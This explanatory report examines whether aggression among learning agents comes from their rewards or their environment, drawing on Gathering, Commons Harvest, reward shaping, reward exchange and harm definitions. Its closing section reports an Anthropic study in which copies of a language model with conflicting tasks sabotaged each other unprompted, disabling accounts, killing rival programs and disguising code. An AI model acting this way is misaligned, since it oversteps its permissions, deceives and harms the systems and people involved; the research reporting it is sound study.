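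Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) write in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning are "completely insensitive to the source of rewards". They also criticise the usual diagram, in which rewards reach the agent from the outside world. An animal finds food outside, but its reward signals come from inside its body, for instance from its dopamine system. They therefore divide the environment into an external part, which contains the food, and an internal part, which turns food into reward. A later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, counts even an animal's muscles as internal environment, so the learner is only the part that makes decisions. On this view, a designer who adds a harm penalty to the reward also changes the agent's environment.

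The built-in penalty and the fine do differ if the agent moves to another game. The fine no longer applies there, but the penalty still does for as long as the agent keeps learning from the same reward function.

A fine in the game's rules and a penalty built into an agent's reward also differ when the agents are not all alike. The fine can apply to every player, but the built-in penalty restrains only the agents that have it. An agent with the penalty may refrain from tagging a rival that lacks it, while the rival keeps tagging that agent.

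Finally, somebody has to detect the tag and collect the fine. If the game detects only half of all tags, an attacker facing a six-point fine loses an average of three points per tag. A built-in penalty also requires detecting harm, but the designer may be able to detect it in a simulator, where the program records every hit.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection to rewards that designers add to those already in the game. Research on these added rewards often doesn't explain where they come from, and a self-interested party may have no good reason to adopt them. Only an authority can impose a fine, but it doesn't need the attacker's consent to do so.

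### An attack worth five apples

A hypothetical apple field, simpler than the one in Gathering, shows how the two causes combine. Two agents can each pick at most 0.5 apples per step. They split the crop equally, and unpicked apples rot. To tag its rival, an agent must stop picking for 5 steps, and the hit then removes the rival for 25 steps. The rival does not fight back, and rewards are not discounted.

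If 0.5 apples appear per step, each agent normally gets 0.25. An attacker gives up 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 apples while it aims. For the next 25 steps it picks 0.5 instead of 0.25, which brings in an extra 6.25. The attack therefore nets 5 apples, and any penalty above 5 makes it a loss. (With a discount factor of 0.99, the attack would be worth about 4.)

If 1 apple appears per step, each agent is already picking as fast as it can. The attacker gains nothing from removing its rival and loses the 2.5 apples it could have picked while aiming, so attacking leaves it worse off even without a penalty.

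| Net value of an attack | No penalty | Penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce: 0.5 apples per step | 5 (attack) | −1 (no attack) |
| Plentiful: 1 apple per step | −2.5 (no attack) | −8.5 (no attack) |

Attacks occur in only one of the four cells, where apples are scarce and there is no penalty. How much of the aggression is due to scarcity and how much to the missing penalty has no general answer, because it depends on which cell is the starting point. In the cell with attacks, either more apples or a penalty would eliminate all of the aggression, so each cause seems to account for 100 per cent of it. In a plentiful field with a penalty, neither making apples scarce nor removing the penalty produces attacks alone, so each cause seems to account for none.

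Garrido-Merchán describes one rule for dividing credit in such cases, the Shapley value, which gives each member of a team the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the members could join. In the example, scarcity adds nothing if it comes first and the whole attack if it comes second, and the same is true of the missing penalty, so each gets half the credit. But any two causes that are both necessary would get half each, so this doesn't help a designer decide which to change.

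The effects of reward and environment on the incentive to attack can be separated. Scarcity raises the value of an attack by 7.5 apples with or without the penalty, and the penalty lowers it by 6 whether apples are scarce or plentiful. Their effects on behaviour can't be separated in the same way, because the agent attacks whenever the total value is above zero and otherwise doesn't attack at all.

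Biologists have had the same argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin distinguishes dividing up the variation in a trait from finding its causes. The share of variation that a statistician attributes to genes depends on which genes and environments are in the sample.

The apple field has the same problem. A hypothetical survey could cover many such fields, with supply and penalties varying independently. If apples are scarce in 90 per cent of the fields and half the fields have a penalty, a standard analysis attributes 82 per cent of the variation in attacks to the penalty, 9 per cent to supply and 9 per cent to the combination. If apples are scarce in half the fields and 90 per cent have no penalty, the same analysis attributes 82 per cent to supply and 9 per cent to the penalty, even though the agents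 respond to apples and penalties in exactly the same way in both surveys.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating statistical effects from measurable factors. Knowing that a crop variety does well in one location doesn't show which feature of the plant or the soil is responsible. Game designers have an easier task than plant breeders because they set the supply and the penalty themselves. They can test each combination directly, so they don't need to infer causes from shares of variation.

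Whether a penalty is large enough to deter an attack depends on the environment. If a tag removes the rival for 100 steps instead of 25, an attack in the scarce field nets 23.75 apples, and a penalty of 6 no longer deters it.

The effect of plenty also depends on the reward. Suppose the agents are rewarded for their lead over the rival. In the scarce field, an attacker gains 5 apples and the rival loses 5, so the lead grows by 10. In the plentiful field, the attacker loses 2.5 apples and the rival loses 12.5, so the lead again grows by 10 and the extra apples do nothing to prevent these agents from attacking.

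### Why some added rewards cannot stop an attack

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot some points for moving closer to its goal. This is called reward shaping. The danger is that the agent will pursue the extra points at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

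F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They also proved that any other added reward may make the agent prefer a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change which behavior is optimal, and for the same reason it is useless as a deterrent. Suppose a designer tries to discourage tagging by giving a potential of −6 to every state in which the rival is out of the game, and 0 to all others. With γ = 0.99, the tag brings an extra reward of −5.94, which looks like a penalty. But the agent then receives an extra 0.06 on each of the next 24 steps and 6 when the rival returns. Discounted to the moment of the tag, these later rewards total exactly 5.94, so the attack is worth as much as it was without shaping.

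The same cancellation happens along any sequence of play. Every later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Each agent still ranks its own policies in the same order, so the game has the same Nash equilibria however many agents receive the extra reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse, that an extra reward of any other form may change the equilibria of some game.

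Potential-based shaping therefore can't remove aggression from a game in which every equilibrium is aggressive. A harm penalty can, because the agent never gets the six points back. Garrido-Merchán says that researchers who add a reward of this kind should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both rewards. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium, so the game is different. Fines, contracts and a faster supply of apples also change the game.

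Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing an agent's initial estimates of how good each state is. When several agents learn together, those estimates can determine which equilibrium they reach.

Devlin and Kudenko tested potential-based reward shaping with two agents in a small coordination game. The first agent could choose a safe reward of 9 or take a risk. If it took the risk, the reward was 10 when both agents then chose the same action and −10 when they didn't. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome in 72 per cent of runs. With potentials that favoured matching actions, they reached it in every run. With potentials that favoured a mismatch, they never reached it, but they settled on the safe 9 rather than the mismatch, which isn't an equilibrium. The agents learned to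 mismatch only when the extra reward was not potential-based.

Shaping might therefore help agents in a game like the Stag Hunt, which has both a good and a bad equilibrium, but it can't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only a bad one.

In three of the four cells of the earlier table, the agents just pick apples, so someone who watches them only in a plentiful field can't tell whether they have a harm penalty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They found that when a method infers a reward function from behaviour, several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. The paper cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. In the apple example, the observer would need to watch the same agents when apples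 are scarce.

### Where rewards come from

Calling a reward function wrong requires a standard to judge it by. Singh, Lewis and Barto provide one by separating reward from fitness. The agent learns directly from the reward, while fitness is an evaluator's score for the agent's whole life. The best reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness across a given set of environments.

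This reward doesn't have to resemble the fitness score. In one experiment, simulated agents lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Their fitness rose by one for each step they were not hungry. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. Agents that gained too much from avoiding thirst didn't eat often enough.

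In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes, so they already knew how when the food appeared.

In both experiments, the best reward depended on the environment. The thirst penalty was useful only because thirsty agents couldn't eat. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) studies the same dependence without a separate fitness score. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent, with random changes, and have more children if they keep up their energy. Rewards for food evolved, and the researchers examined how the environment affected their form.

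Whether it is a mistake to leave harm out of a reward function therefore depends on the designer's purpose and the environments the agents will face. A designer who wants peace needs no penalty if they expect the agents to work only in plentiful fields, but needs a penalty of more than five points if they expect scarce ones. If the designer wants only the largest harvest for a single agent, the best reward for a scarce field may well be one that leads to attacks.

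### How much agents must share

It is still possible to measure how far a game's incentives are from cooperation. Willis and colleagues do this with reward exchange, in which every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, the reward of agent i becomes

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] · (sum of the others' rewards)

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while still being better off cooperating. With two players, the formula is the same as Peysakhovich and Lerer's, with a weight of 1 − s on the partner's reward.

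In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), cooperating became the better choice once that weight passed 1/4, so the self-interest level is 3/4. Defecting always gains a player 1 point and takes 3 from the other. After the exchange, the defector keeps a share s of the 1-point gain and bears a share 1 − s of the 3-point loss. These are equal when s = 3(1 − s), which gives s = 3/4.

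Peysakhovich and Lerer changed what an agent values, whereas reward exchange moves reward between agents that still value only their own. The exchange also binds every agent that joins, and unlike a contract about particular actions, it doesn't require anyone to specify which actions are harmful.

However, it needs a currency that all the agents value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. Some agents may also refuse to join. In Chicken, for example, a player that expects its opponent to cooperate can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 if both sign and cooperate.

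The invented apple field shows how the required sharing depends on supply. The table gives the effect of one attack on a peaceful rival.

| Apples per step | Attacker's gain | Rival's loss | An attack doesn't pay if agents keep less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 95% |
| 1.0 | −2.5 | 12.5 | no sharing needed |

At 0.6 apples per step, for example, an agent that keeps 65 per cent of its reward breaks even by attacking, because it gains 0.65 × 3.5 from the attack and loses 0.35 × 6.5 through its share of the rival's harvest. As apples become more plentiful, agents can keep more of their own reward without attacking. The environment therefore determines how much weight an agent must give to others' rewards to avoid attacking.

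The self-interest level also depends on the number of agents. In one n-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point, and cooperating gives the others 3 points, split equally. Willis and colleagues show that the self-interest level is then 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three players and 1/4 for ten. As the group grows, each player has a smaller stake in any other player's reward.

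But if the players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only a single neighbour, each can keep more of its reward than it would by sharing equally. However large the circle, each player can keep 3/4 of its reward and give the other quarter to the one player whose cooperation it depends on. How much agents have to share therefore depends on who can affect whom as well as on how many there are.

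### The self-interest level of learned games

In a game like Harvest, nobody can calculate the self-interest level by hand, because cooperation is a matter of degree and the agents learn their policies through training. In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues estimated it by experiment in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents.

Training began with a single agent, and others were added one at a time until the game was full. Each agent learned only from its own reward. The share of reward that agents kept was then lowered in steps, and training continued at each step. The self-interest level was the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. Cooperation is hard to learn from selfish policies, so if the agents still learn it, the sharing is probably enough to draw them out of a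 bad equilibrium.

Commons Harvest is a version of Harvest for seven agents. With two to four agents, the apples kept growing in all five training runs, although every agent was selfish. With five to seven, the agents ate all the apples and none grew back. The reward was one point per apple throughout. An agent that eats an apple gets the whole benefit, but the loss from slower regrowth is spread over the group, so the incentive to overeat increases with the number of agents.

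Reward exchange restored the harvest without removing any agents. The table shows the average total reward at the end of training for the shares closest to the threshold. Clean Up, a version of Cleanup, also had seven agents.

| Share kept | Weight of own reward against one other agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 to 1 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 to 1 | 540 | 4,173 |
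| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.7 to 1 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level of Commons Harvest at at least 0.29 but below 0.33, and that of Clean Up at at least 0.25 but below 0.29. Both levels are low, since an agent that keeps a seventh of its reward (0.14) already weighs everyone's reward equally. But an agent that keeps 0.29 still values its own apple two and a half times as much as anyone else's. In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean full time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

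The difference between the two games is less certain than the ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the total at a share of 0.29 was worse than the best total (p = 0.06), which Willis and colleagues counted as a difference because they used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same range as Commons Harvest. They tested nine levels of sharing, so the ranges are the gaps between neighbouring levels. They ran each condition only five times, and note that longer training or more runs might change the results.

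The estimate also depends on where training starts. When agents began with policies they had learned alone, and so had not learned to compete, they still learned to cooperate, though more slowly, even when they kept slightly more than the self-interest level. "Cooperation" here means the best result these learners achieved, which can be far below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, seven cooperating agents together collected less than a single agent did alone. The study measured total reward, not attacks, so its direct evidence is about overeating and neglected cleaning.

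The third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give 1 point to the eater, green ones, which give 2 points divided among everyone, and blue ones, which give 3 points divided among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Reward exchange slightly lowered the group's total, even though eating red looks like the selfish choice. When Willis and colleagues mixed more and less cooperative policies, the group did best with one defector, whereas in a social dilemma every additional cooperator should raise the total.

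Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones will later benefit when others eat the new ones, so green is the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents that began training in a full group didn't discover this, because the benefit came too late for them to connect it with the choice. They ate almost only red mushrooms, and all did badly. Agents that started alone and met the others one at a time learned to eat green, even though the rewards and mushrooms were the same.

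## What is lost when all harm is penalised

The selfish agents in Commons Harvest ruined their group by eating too fast, so a penalty on attacks would not have saved the apples. Attacks did protect the apples in the earlier game that Commons Harvest is based on. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes that game, in which agents could remove each other with a beam, much as in Gathering. Once the agents had learned to fight, they stopped running out of apples. A penalty that ended the fighting might have brought the shortage back.

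### The commons game

Twelve agents share a large map with patches of apples, and each apple is worth one point. As in Harvest, an empty spot can grow a new apple only if other apples remain within two squares. The chance of regrowth per step is 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with five or more. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Fisheries and groundwater pose the same problem of restraint. Economists call them common-pool resources, and standard models predict that self-interested users will exhaust them, which is known as the tragedy of the commons. Real communities often avoid this, usually by negotiating. The agents in the commons game can't negotiate, so the experiment tests what they can achieve by trial and error alone.

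The beam and the learners resemble those in Gathering, and a hit again gives neither agent any points. Here a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

The total harvest doesn't show whether agents shared the apples or fought over them, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures, which Gallego's 2026 study also used.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples collected per step by the whole group |
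| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents that are in the game and not tagged out |

For N agents with harvests R, equality is

E = 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · ΣRᵢ)

where the upper sum covers every pair of agents in both orders. Two agents with 30 and 10 apples have an equality of 0.75. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, equality falls to 1/12. Sustainability is about 500 when agents eat at a steady rate for all 1,000 steps, and about 250 when they eat steadily but run out halfway.

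### Three phases of learning

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples, because it bore the whole loss from overeating. Groups of agents improved less steadily, going through three phases that Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

The naïvety phase lasted for about the first 900 episodes. The agents at first moved at random and picked any apples they came across. Firing gained them nothing while apples were plentiful, so they soon learned not to fire, and peace rose. The group collected nearly as many apples as it ever would.

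Then the agents became so quick at finding and picking apples that the patches had no time to recover, and by about step 500 of each episode no apples were left. At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. They hadn't yet started fighting, so tagging can't explain the collapse.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. With so few apples left, an agent could now gain by removing a rival, as in Gathering. The agents learned to tag first when apples were very scarce, then when they were increasingly plentiful. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their starting levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute this rise to agents being unable to eat while they are out of the game. If each of the twelve agents spent a quarter of its time tagged out, for example, the apples would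 have to support only nine agents on average.

To check this, they repeated the experiment with the tagging action disabled. The agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability finished considerably lower than with tagging enabled. The same explanation fits Commons Harvest, where only the smaller groups of selfish agents kept the apples growing.

Taking the weapon away, as Loukides advised, would therefore have had different effects in the two games. Apples in Gathering regrow after a fixed time however many agents are eating, so the supply doesn't depend on the beam. In the commons game, only tagging limited the harvest. Nobody tested a penalty for tagging there, but one large enough to stop all firing would have nearly the same effect as removing the beam.

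### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it harvested without exhausting the apples. It ranged over a smaller area than the unarmed agents and collected more. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining map. Like an agent playing alone, the armed agent had reason to leave some apples, because they would still be there for it later. Lobster fishers and people playing a comparable game in the laboratory have divided up territory in a similar way.

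In another set of runs, every agent could fire and the researchers varied the walls. Harvests were most unequal on maps where each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. The first agent to learn this took most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up when one region had denser apples, which regrow faster. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls.

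The game in these experiments had no rule limiting how many agents could harvest a patch, but agents imposed a limit by harming each other through tagging. They did not need to intend to conserve the apples, because removing a rival already benefited the agent that tagged it. After thousands of episodes, fighting had brought the group's harvest to only slightly above its level when agents moved at random, and the agents spent part of their time out of the game.

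### Restraint without attacks

A better rule can protect the apples without tagging. Contracts did this in Harvest, as did reward exchange in Commons Harvest, though both need an enforcer. Agents can also show restraint because of what they value.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven agents in a version of Commons Harvest with the same fining beam as Harvest. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then applied that prediction to what it saw the others doing. When an agent stripped a patch of apples, its estimate of the others' future reward fell, and training reinforced the action less. These agents collected twice as many points as ordinary learners and ate their apples four times as late on average. They still collected several times as many points when they could see only part of the map.

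Agents that could read the others' actual rewards collected even more apples, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. Neither restraint nor fighting therefore guarantees equality. Envy had protected the apples in the Harvest experiments of Hughes and colleagues, but here, groups of inequity-averse agents with access to everyone's rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and finished with an average total of −1,935.

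Wei and colleagues saw something like the tragedy phase in their version of Harvest. Selfish pairs improved quickly early in training, then got worse as they learned to exhaust the apples. Pairs with a combined preference for altruism and fairness learned more slowly but finished near the selfish pairs' earlier peak, and they collected apples at an almost constant rate through each episode. In a similar game, McKee and colleagues found that the more prosocial an agent's target was, the more often it left a patch's last apples alone and the farther it stayed from other agents. This spacing reduces the pressure on each patch, much as territories do, but doesn't require agents to drive each other away.

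### How harmless agents get exploited

Most of these groups contained only agents with the changed reward. An agent that won't harm others can do much worse when it meets one that will, because it can't make exploitation unprofitable.

Perolat and colleagues estimated how much agents would collect in groups that mixed tagging and non-tagging policies. Late in training, taggers collected more than non-taggers in every mixture, so each agent did best by tagging and the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group did best with seven non-taggers. Once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional one helped the taggers and hurt the other non-taggers.

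Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, varied concern for others in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Their agents predict the partner's next move and then choose the action with the best weighted payoff, using the same formula as Peysakhovich and Lerer, with a weight w on the partner. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is

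5w − p − 1

With w above 0.4, this is positive whatever the partner does. When both agents had the same weight, they cooperated in more than 80 per cent of rounds at w = 0.5 and almost always at higher weights. But when an agent with a weight of 0.6 met one with a weight of 0, the selfish agent defected and the other kept cooperating, so the selfish agent earned 5 points more per round. The generous agent kept cooperating because, by the formula, its advantage from doing so was 1 if its partner was sure to cooperate and 2 if its partner was sure to defect. The advantage was larger against a defector because a defector gains more from a partner's cooperation. Better predictions couldn't help, because an agent with this weight cooperates even when it expects its partner to defect.

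The two agents still earned a total of 5 points a round, more than the 2 they would have earned if both had defected. A designer who looked only at the total might not notice that one agent was earning nothing.

Concern for others can be conditional. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents based on a small language model, Gemma 2. Some pairs had two ordinary selfish learners. In others, one agent was a "shaper", which updated its policy only after its opponent had done so several times, so it could learn how its own moves affected the opponent's learning. Two ordinary learners both defected and earned 1.00 each per round. A selfish shaper earned 3.96 and left its ordinary opponent with 0.10. That opponent wasn't designed to be harmless, so an agent can be open to exploitation simply because it treats its rival as fixed.

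When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it ended up cooperating while its opponent defected. When they gave it an extra reward only for mutual cooperation, both agents cooperated and the opponent earned 2.86 per round. An agent that values its opponent's payoff unconditionally is rewarded even when the opponent exploits it, whereas a bonus for mutual cooperation stops as soon as the opponent defects.

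Retaliation is an older solution. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. The table shows what a selfish player would earn over 100 rounds with the payoffs from Albarracin and colleagues' study.

| Selfish player's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 500 | 104 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 300 |

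An agent gets more reward by defecting if its partner always cooperates, but by cooperating if its partner plays tit-for-tat. Albarracin and colleagues found that planning several moves ahead greatly increased cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, but slightly reduced it when the agent expected little reciprocity. Games like Harvest have no single cooperative move to copy, so *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a learning method that reciprocates over longer stretches of behaviour. Agents using it produced prosocial outcomes when playing with selfish learners, in pairs and in groups of five.

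A penalty on all harm would discourage this kind of defence. Defecting in reply to a defector lowers the defector's payoff from 5 to 1, so an agent penalised for every point others lose would receive a penalty for 4 points of harm in each round of retaliation.

### What a penalty must distinguish

The same tag can be an attack, a defence or a punishment, and an agent can hurt others without tagging anyone. The table compares a penalty for tagging with a penalty for any loss an agent causes to another.

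| Conduct | Example in the commons game | Penalty for tags applies | Penalty for losses applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Tagging a rival to take its apples | Yes | Yes |
| Defence | Tagging an intruder before it strips a patch | Yes | Yes |
| Punishment | Tagging an agent because it stripped a patch | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary competition | Reaching an apple before a rival | No | Yes |
| Overharvesting | Eating the last apple in a patch | No | Yes |

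A penalty for tags would suppress the defence of a patch but leave its destruction unpenalised. A penalty for losses covers the destruction, but it also applies to ordinary picking, and if it is large enough, the safest policy is to pick nothing. Mohamed and colleagues found this problem in Clean Up. Agents that could read the others' rewards and were strongly penalised for being ahead stopped eating and harvested nothing in any trial run. An agent that had just eaten counted as far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though new apples were about to grow for the cleaner.

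Defence and punishment also need separate treatment. Defence can work even if the intruder learns nothing, because the tag removes it from the game while the patch recovers. Punishment comes after the damage and helps only if it changes later behaviour. It also has to target the agent that did the damage. The envious agents in Harvest had a reason to fine whoever was ahead, whether or not that agent had overeaten, and a spiteful agent would not need an offence to punish anyone. An agent therefore needs to know not only that a hit occurred, but also what the target was doing and what would have happened without the tag.

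### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

h = expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual)

U measures how well off the person is. Taking the maximum prevents gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

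They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is 80 per cent with either, but the first treatment kills no one. The second kills a fifth of the half who would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

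A harm-averse agent then maximises

V = U − k·h

where k sets how heavily harm counts. The loss from doing so can be small. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose a little below the most effective one reduced harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. They also proved that a score based only on actions and their outcomes is not enough in general. Under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make its best policy needlessly harmful, even after retraining. A fixed charge per tag is a score of this kind.

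In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm by comparing a person's wellbeing with a default level, without requiring a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if that alternative would have left them at least as well off as the action did.

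Their definition of causation allows some facts to stay fixed while the action changes. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple comparison finds no harm. But if we remove the heart attack and keep fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death.

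A hypothetical example in the commons game shows how the definitions differ. Agent A can tag agent B. If A does nothing, too many agents harvest the patch and it dies, so B gets 3 apples. If A tags B, the patch survives and B gets 6. If the patch had survived without a tag, B would have got 10.

| Definition | Baseline | Verdict on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | A does not tag, and the patch dies | No harm, since B gains 3 apples |
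| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | A does not tag, but the patch stays alive | Harm of 4 apples |
| Beckers and colleagues | B is entitled to 10 apples | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | B is entitled to 3 apples | No harm |

Richens and colleagues offer both calculations because they measure different things. Total harm includes everything the tag led to, while direct harm leaves out the tag's effect on the patch. The choice between them can change what an agent does. Suppose A acts purely in B's interest and the designer puts direct harm into the formula for V. Tagging is then worth 6 − 4k and doing nothing is worth 3. If k is above 0.75, A does nothing, the patch dies, and the penalty meant to protect B leaves B with half as many apples.

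Beckers and colleagues' distinction between harm and strict harm allows for this. They discuss a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by steering into a fence to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer can say that doing nothing would have hurt Bob more, so the car did not strictly harm him. Bob can reply that the car should have alerted him, because he would then have avoided both the fence and the crash. B can make the same reply. If A could have kept the patch alive with a warning that left B with 8 apples, the tag was strict harm relative to B's entitlement of 10. Whether a harmful action was justified therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes, and a game with no warnings or contracts includes few.

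Each group criticises the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues object that using a default action can hide harm. If a doctor gives the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the measured harm is zero when the default is to give that medicine. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right comparison in this case is with no treatment.

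They in turn object that measuring harm against a default level of wellbeing can miss a theft. If Alice steals from Bob and a colleague then gives him the same amount, Bob is back at his normal level, so the theft doesn't count as harm. Likewise, tagging an agent that still reached its usual harvest wouldn't count as harm. They also argue that Beckers and colleagues count too many things as harm. In one of their examples, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to rescue him. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, the officer counts as a cause of the death, although he could not have saved the soldier.

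The theft objection is strong for a game in which agents meet many times, because a single level of wellbeing can't represent separate injuries. But both definitions require a causal model of what would have happened otherwise. A programmer can find this out in a simulator by replaying an episode without the tag, but outside a simulator the agent has to estimate it. Searching through all the alternatives, as Beckers and colleagues' definition requires, also becomes impractical when there are many actions and outcomes.

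Neither definition separates punishment from attack. A tag can take the same number of apples from its target whether the target had just stripped a patch or had done nothing wrong. The designer has to supply that difference through the default, and defaults depend on custom. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip, which harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. In the commons game, whether an agent that drives another out of a patch is attacking or defending its property depends on who owns the patch, but the rules don't assign patches to anyone.

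## What experiments with language-model agents show

Every Gathering agent began by acting at random, so whatever it later did to its rival came from its reward and the rules of the game. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained before the experiment starts. Its developer first trains it to predict enormous amounts of human writing (pretraining), then to follow instructions, complete tasks and refuse some requests. This training can leave two models with different habits, so they may behave differently in the same situation under the same instructions. Researchers can therefore study the effects of the model and the situation separately, by changing one while keeping the other fixed.

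In most of these experiments, no score adjusts the model while it acts, so "reward" can mean either its instruction, such as to maximise profit, or the habits it learned from rewards in training. In both cases the remedy is to change the agent, so large differences between models in the same situation favour blaming the reward. If one model behaves very differently from one situation to the next, that favours blaming the environment. If every capable model attacks whenever goals collide, aggression looks more like the default.

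### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave three copies of one model the same Python program to rewrite (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Each copy had to convert it to a different language, so they couldn't all succeed. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all three worked on the program on a fourth. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

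With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another without being told to. This sabotage was aggression in the same sense as tagging. The agents disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down rival programs and disguised their own code as someone else's.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were settled by force or not settled at all. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

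A run that ended in a truce could still include serious attacks. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Counting attacks could therefore rank the models differently from counting truces. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action faster.

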